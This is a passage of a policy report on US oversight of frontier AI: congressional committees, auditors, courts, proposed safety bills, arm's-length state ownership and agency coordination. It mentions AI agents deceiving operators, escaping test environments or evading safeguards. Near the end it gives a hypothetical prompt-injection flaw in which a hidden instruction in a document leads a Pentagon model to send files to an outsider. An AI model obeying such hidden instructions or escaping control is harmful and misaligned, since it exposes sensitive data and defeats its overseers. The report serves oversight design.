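The accord is public, but Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported for Defense One on 5 August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. White House staff had met companies the day before to discuss the unpublished testing framework, so the secret measures may have overlapped with that framework.

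There are good reasons to keep some safety measures secret for a time. A public description of how a company contains its AI agents could help an attacker get around the containment, and a flaw may need fixing before anyone announces it. These reasons apply to technical details and are much weaker grounds for hiding which companies have made commitments or how long those commitments last.

Keeping the terms secret is harder to defend because they are connected to contracts. A vendor that offers a safety measure to keep its government business has a reason to suggest a cheap one, and officials who need the vendor's model have a reason to accept it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the measure was a good one without seeing the terms.

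The lawmakers had a point about the lack of a settled policy. In June alone, the government set up a voluntary testing channel, imposed export controls on one developer and privately asked another to delay a release. The force and the accord make policy more orderly, but Congress has approved neither.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they will choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and usually control subpoenas. Democrats and outside groups have said they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. The force's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress begins.

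Congressional committees can publish records that agencies have not released. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the Commerce Department's export licences. They showed that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The companies' announcements would not have included these figures.

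House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Democrats will have much more power to investigate starting in January, when they can demand documents without Republican support.

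Congressional committees divide their work by department, which makes the three roles hard to examine together. The House Science Committee (2026) discussed CAISI's work in its papers for a January hearing on the AI Action Plan. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's purchases, and the intelligence committees oversee the NSA. If the government took a stake in OpenAI, an inquiry into whether the stake had affected a test or a contract would involve at least three committees.

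A select committee on AI could oversee the government's testing, buying and investing together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, whom he defeated to remain Democratic leader, had supported one.

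House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. It may work faster than a committee because it can use members' contacts in industry and intelligence. But it has no subpoena power, so people can refuse to talk to it.

Secrecy limits some committees more than others. The intelligence committees can receive classified briefings on the NSA's cyber benchmark, but their members cannot tell the public what they learn. The science committees may have trouble finding out why the NSA reached a different conclusion from CAISI. White House discussions are even harder to examine, because presidents often claim executive privilege, a right to keep their advisers' advice confidential. The force's four leaders all run agencies or offices that Congress can question, but Wiles does not run one.

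### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office can look at several departments at once, so it could compare CAISI's test results with the Pentagon's purchases and the Commerce Department's investments, and publish what it found. When it audited the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, it gave Congress staffing figures and warnings that the department had not volunteered.

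GAO cannot make an agency follow its recommendations. Its audits often take a year or more, and a developer may replace a model several times before an audit is finished. GAO's access to a company's records generally depends on the terms of a government contract. A developer that only lets CAISI test a model has not sold anything to the government, so GAO would probably have to rely on CAISI's files.

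Many GAO auditors have security clearances, and the office can write classified reports. But GAO cannot sue an agency for records on activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The NSA's work on the cyber benchmark might be one of those activities.

Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine and can usually see records that outsiders cannot. The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate whether anyone pressed CAISI to delay a report, and the Pentagon's could investigate whether the AI office ignored a bad test result. Neither can easily follow a decision into another department, and the White House has no inspector general. If CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, as former officials told the Associated Press, Commerce's inspector general might find CAISI's messages but would have no authority over the people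 who answered them.

The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect intelligence or military plans, but the law requires notice to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

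### The courts

Unlike auditors and inspectors, courts can order the government to stop an action. They can also disclose documents. The public knows the dates and contents of Michael's memo on Anthropic largely because Anthropic sued and a judge in California examined the record.

However, only someone who has suffered a legal injury can bring a case. Anthropic could sue over its exclusion from contracts, but an ordinary citizen who suspected that CAISI had been too lenient with a developer probably could not. A rival that had lost a contract might have a better claim, but it would still need evidence linking the loss to CAISI's test.

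The government can show classified evidence to a judge without letting the other side see it. It can also ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends a case. Journalists and campaigners can sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified material, trade secrets and internal advice. Most records of a pre-deployment test could fall under at least one of these exemptions.

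Courts have the least to review when an arrangement is voluntary. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, there was no known order for a judge to strike down. A customer who lost early access would have had to prove that the request was really a command. OpenAI was the company best able to supply that proof, but it had agreed to the delay.

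## Proposed designs for joining or separating the roles

By December 2026, members of Congress and one AI company had drafted several laws on how the government deals with AI developers, but Congress had passed none of them. Some would give one body power over releases, and another would attach conditions to military contracts. The financial rescues of 2008 and 2009 offer a way to keep the state's shares away from the officials who make policy. A government can also leave its agencies as they are and require them to consult each other.

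### One body with authority over release

Five proposals would give a federal body, or testers it approves, a larger role in evaluating new models. They range from voluntary tests to a mandatory review that can hold back a release.

| Proposal, 2026 | Who tests | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June) | CAISI, by agreement | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private organisations | The Commerce secretary |
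| Senator Cantwell's framework (October) | Government and private testers | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| American AI Security Act (November) | NSA | In effect, the NSA |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June. The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Testing would stay voluntary, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) denies the centre's director any power to make or enforce rules.

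The bill would still fix several of CAISI's weaknesses. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, which would make it harder to leave CAISI out of a group like the Super Intelligence Force. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre would have to publish its definition of the systems it covers, whereas the June order keeps the NSA's threshold secret. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The Commerce Department would choose the director.

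A company's information would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This should make developers more candid. But if CAISI learned of a danger from a developer's files, Commerce could not use those files to restrict the model. If Commerce tried to impose export controls based on the files, a court would probably have to decide whether the controls counted as regulation.

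The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current funding, and let the centre hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The whole section would expire after five years. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

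The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is much stronger. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In an earlier draft, CAISI would have certified the auditors and received their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

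The Commerce Department would hold that power, and it already owns shares in many technology companies. If it also held a stake in OpenAI, it could gain from its secretary's decision to suspend a rival's model or not to suspend OpenAI's. The private auditors would help only if someone outside the department also received their findings.

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA its model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reported.

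The deadline protects companies from an endless review, but a busy agency could clear a dangerous model by default. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements submitted one new model and one major update every three months, the NSA would have 40 reviews a year. Three or four would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, or six or seven if each took 60. The NSA could probably staff that many. A greater worry is that an administration that wanted a model released could let the deadline pass instead of approving the model.

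Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. When he announced the bill in September, he said its purpose was to deploy AI safely, not to stop it, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. His argument about clearances is persuasive for cyber and weapons tests, but the NSA would still have a conflict of interest because it belongs to the Pentagon, which buys the models. Having the Commerce Department write the rules offers some protection, but the NSA would still make the individual recommendations.

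Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would divide testing by expertise. NIST would set safety standards, and government and private testers would continuously check models against them. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts. Private testers might be well suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

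Continuous testing suits products that change every few months better than a single review before release does. But Cantwell's six-point framework has no legislative text, and it leaves open what happens to a developer that fails testing, which could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell may be able to settle that question herself, since the Democrats' victory puts her in line to chair the committee.

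Anthropic's draft bill would put the most obstacles in front of a government trying to stop a model. The policy framework behind it covers companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

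Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent and foreseeable disaster, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would also have to involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped from its developer. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

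The company had a recent reason to want a judge involved. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that it called the June export controls on its models "disproportionate" and warned that the same standard could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Under the company's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge how the reported weakness in the models' safeguards could soon cause a catastrophe. That would have been difficult if, as the company maintained, the weakness was minor and common to other models.

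The law firm Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused damage on the scale of the draft's thresholds. The government could still use the power, because the thresholds apply to foreseeable harm and a judge could act before anyone was hurt. But early evidence about a new model is often uncertain, and a judge might wait too long for better evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

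The evaluators' pay is another weak point. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If developers could also choose their evaluators, they might not rehire strict ones. Commerce could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators from its register and paying them from a common fund.

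Opponents of a powerful central body fear that officials would use it to favour or punish companies. Just Security noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models in June. But current law does not prevent officials from favouring or punishing companies either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 already amount to a licensing system. If so, a statute with a published threshold, a deadline and an appeal to a court would limit officials more than current arrangements do.

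None of the five proposals was close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by the House Science Committee had reached the floor by 17 September. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Any bill that passes the new Democratic Congress will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

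### Conditions on purchase

A government can demand information from a company as a condition of doing business with it, without claiming power over what the company sells to others. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, take this approach in their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

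According to Vincent, these companies would have to describe their security measures, say who can access their models' weights, and disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

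The seven days could therefore start long after the first sign of a flaw. If an engineer noticed a flaw on 1 March and the company did not conclude that it was material until 20 March, the report would not be due until 27 March. A stricter rule would start the seven days when the company first had good reason to suspect a serious flaw and let it correct the report later, but the Pentagon would then receive more false alarms.

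The $100 million threshold could also leave gaps. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four frontier developers had ceilings of $200 million each, so all four would qualify if the law counted ceilings, but some might not if it counted only money the department had paid. A developer might also avoid the rule by supplying its model through a cloud provider or software company that holds the contract, which is how Claude first reached the Pentagon.

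A company could avoid the conditions by not selling to the military. A $200 million contract is small for a developer that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. But Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars when the Pentagon excluded it and discouraged its other customers, so few developers would readily give up the department's business.

Companies may worry more about what the Pentagon does with their reports, since a vendor in a dispute like Anthropic's would be giving its opponent a list of its model's faults. The department could send the reports to a security office that takes no part in contract talks, and the law could forbid purchasing staff from using a promptly filed report to justify punishing the vendor. Purchasing staff would still need to know about the flaw, because they have to decide whether to keep using the model.

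The bill would give the Pentagon information from vendors that its own tests cannot supply, because a vendor sees how its model behaves for millions of other users. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department itself to assess the AI it uses. The two sources would complement each other, since testers could use a vendor's report to decide what to look for.

The annual defence bill is the easiest way to pass such a measure, because Congress enacts one almost every year. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the fiscal 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations in military AI. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's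 had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators began combining the two texts after the November elections. They disagreed most about total defence spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Lau and colleagues noted that House leaders of both parties wanted to add restrictions on chip sales to China. The bill was still unfinished at the start of December, so any rule for AI vendors could change or disappear.

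### Ownership at arm's length

If the government takes shares in AI developers, it can limit what its officials may do with those shares. The US Treasury tried this with General Motors, of which it owned about 61% when the company emerged from bankruptcy in July 2009. The Treasury promised not to run the company's daily business or put government employees on its board. It also promised to vote only on choosing directors and on major events such as a merger, and to sell its shares as soon as practicable.

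These rules applied only after the government had set its initial conditions. In March 2009, before the government owned any shares, the Obama administration pushed out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. The rules also did not bind Congress. GM put off closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts after Barney Frank, an influential congressman from the state, telephoned its new chief executive. The Treasury kept its promise to give up its stake, selling its last shares in December 2013 at a loss of more than $10 billion.

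The government kept more distance from the insurer AIG. A trust held shares with nearly 80% of the votes, and three independent trustees decided how to cast them, while the Treasury kept the financial benefit. Trustees who do not work for a minister can refuse requests from a minister that a civil servant might have to obey, but voters have no way to remove them.

In November 2008 Britain set up a company, UK Financial Investments, to manage its shares in rescued banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds, on a commercial basis. The Treasury owned the company, but it had its own board. The arrangement kept ministers out of most lending decisions, but the banks still faced political pressure. In January 2012 Royal Bank of Scotland's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus worth nearly £1 million after weeks of political criticism, although the bank's board had approved it.

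The *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommend that governments separate their role as owner from their role as regulator, preferably with all their shares under a single ownership body. That body should report to parliament and let company boards do their work, and state-owned companies should compete for public contracts on the same terms as everyone else. The guidelines cover companies a state controls, so they would not formally apply to a 5% stake in OpenAI. They would fit Senator Sanders's plan for half ownership well, although he wants the state to use its votes.

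Non-voting shares would stop a president from using the stake to choose directors, but the state would still have a financial interest in OpenAI's test results. If a bad result cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the state would lose $4.26 billion on a 5% stake at the March 2026 valuation. An independent trustee would not reduce that loss, but would make it harder for officials to protect the investment.

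The trustee could reduce the conflict much more by selling the shares and buying a broad fund. Suppose the $42.6 billion went into a fund in which OpenAI made up 1% of the assets. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would then cost the state:

$42.6 billion × 0.01 × 0.10 = $42.6 million

This is a hundredth of the original loss. Selling so many shares would take time, especially just after a stock market listing, when early investors usually have to wait several months to sell. Selling would also disappoint people who want the public to own part of OpenAI in particular.

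Any trustee would need information barriers between itself and CAISI's testers. The testers should not tell the trustee about a flaw before the public knows, because the trustee could sell early at another investor's expense. The trustee should not tell the testers how a finding would affect the share price. Even an innocent sale would look suspicious if CAISI announced a serious flaw the following week. The Treasury dealt with a similar problem by selling GM shares under written plans it had fixed in advance.

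Barriers between staff do not help much if the same cabinet secretary oversees both sides. A trustee for AI shares should therefore not report to the Commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, or to the Treasury secretary, who helps run the June testing framework. Congress could make the trustee a separate body that publishes its votes and trading plans, which would partly answer the complaint that trustees are unaccountable.

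The Senate's defence bill would take a smaller step by limiting the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, creating an oversight board and requiring briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). These provisions could be a useful model, but they would not cover shares held by Commerce or by a separate fund.

### Formal coordination without merger

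In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that Congress often gives several agencies parts of the same problem, that this overlap is hard to remove, and that merging agencies will not solve the problems overlap causes. Overlap can also be useful, because agencies bring different expertise and can check each other. They recommended managing it with duties to consult, written agreements and joint rules, and thought the president was especially well placed to make agencies use them.

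Under a weak duty to consult, an agency must ask for an opinion but may ignore it. Federal law on hydroelectric dams imposes a stronger duty. When wildlife agencies recommend ways to protect fish, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes the final decision, but it must either include the recommendations in the dam's licence or publish its reasons for refusing.

The bill to put CAISI into law contains a weak version of this design. The centre's director would have to consult the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security, the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office, and the Commerce secretary would report to Congress on these consultations each year. But the Pentagon would not have to consult CAISI before it bought a model. Requiring it to do so, and to reply in writing whenever it rejected CAISI's advice, would cost very little and would give auditors a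 record to examine.

Written agreements between agencies are faster because they don't need Congress's approval. CAISI already has one with the General Services Administration about testing tools. A similar agreement with the Pentagon could name the people who receive a test result, set a deadline for sending it and describe how to protect the developer's secrets. Developers would have to accept this sharing in their own agreements with CAISI, or they might regard it as a breach of confidence. Usually no one can sue an agency for ignoring an agreement with another agency, so much would depend on whether the agencies' leaders cared about it.

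Joint rules take longer but bind companies as well as agencies. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued rules on car emissions and fuel economy together, so that a manufacturer could build one fleet to meet both. If Congress passed both the Banks–Gillibrand bill and the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer might have to report the same flaw to the Pentagon and to Commerce, under different deadlines and definitions. A joint rule could provide one form, one deadline and one list of recipients.

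Anthropic's separate disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department show what can happen without coordination. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, described the disputes together in July. It suggested that Congress could increase its oversight, write new laws or wait for the courts to rule, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Court rulings would clarify each department's powers but would not require the departments to coordinate.

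Critics say coordination produces meetings instead of decisions and leaves no one accountable. They are partly right, since a group of agencies can delay a hard choice for months. Giving one agency the final decision and the others a deadline for their advice would solve this. A president can enforce that arrangement, as Freeman and Rossi hoped, but can also use the same meetings to make every agency agree with him. A written objection from CAISI would be harder to suppress if the law required that a copy go to Congress.

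### One serious flaw under each design

Suppose CAISI finds a flaw in a model that the Pentagon uses to plan supply shipments. An instruction hidden in an ordinary document makes the model send files to an outsider in 30 of 100 attempts. The government owns 5% of the developer. CAISI tells the developer the same day, and the developer needs 20 days to train and test a fix.

| Design | Who learns of the flaw | Who decides | How fast |
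|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | The developer; the Pentagon only if someone tells it | The Pentagon, for its own use | No deadline |
| NSA review | The NSA, when it next reviews the model | The NSA, for the next version | 30 to 60 days from submission |
| Commerce order or court case | Commerce | The Commerce secretary or a judge | Perhaps days, but only for a catastrophe |
| Conditions on purchase | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Seven days after the company finds the flaw material |
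| Arm's-length ownership | The trustee, when the public does | The Pentagon, without the trustee | No deadline |
| Formal coordination | The Pentagon and the developer | The Pentagon, with reasons in writing | As the agreement sets, such as three days |

A single powerful body would be little help here, because the NSA would review models before release and this one is already in use. If the fix counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to submit it on day 20 and might not be able to install it until day 50, or day 80 with an extension. Congress could avoid this delay by letting developers release urgent repairs at once and having the NSA check them afterwards.

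Commerce might not be able to act either. Stolen supply plans could get soldiers killed, but officials would have to show that the flaw met the legal definition of a catastrophe. If they could not, the model would stay on the market under both the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and Anthropic's draft. The Pentagon could presumably still switch off its own copy under Anthropic's draft, though the ban on other agencies suspending a model should be worded to make that clear.

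The Banks–Gillibrand bill would notify the right people. If the company took five days to decide that the flaw was material and then used all seven days, the Pentagon would learn on day 12. An agreement requiring CAISI to send serious findings to the buyer within three days would get the information there nine days sooner. The agreement would also work if the company disputed the finding, because CAISI would not need the company to agree that the flaw was material.

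An independent trustee would not speed up any of this, but would matter if someone at Commerce wanted to withhold the finding until after a share sale. If the trading plan were fixed in advance, delaying the news would not help officials time a sale. A delay could still get the government a higher price on a sale already in the plan, so the deadline for informing the Pentagon would have to apply whatever the government owned.

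Under nearly every design, the Pentagon would have to make the hardest decision, which is whether to keep using a risky model. An officer may have no other way to plan shipments during an operation and may reasonably prefer a risky model to none. The department could limit the danger within hours by blocking the model from reading outside documents while keeping it for other work. If an officer needed the full version, a senior official outside the purchasing office could approve it in writing for a few days at a time and send the approval to CAISI. The testers could then report whether the restrictions blocked the attack.
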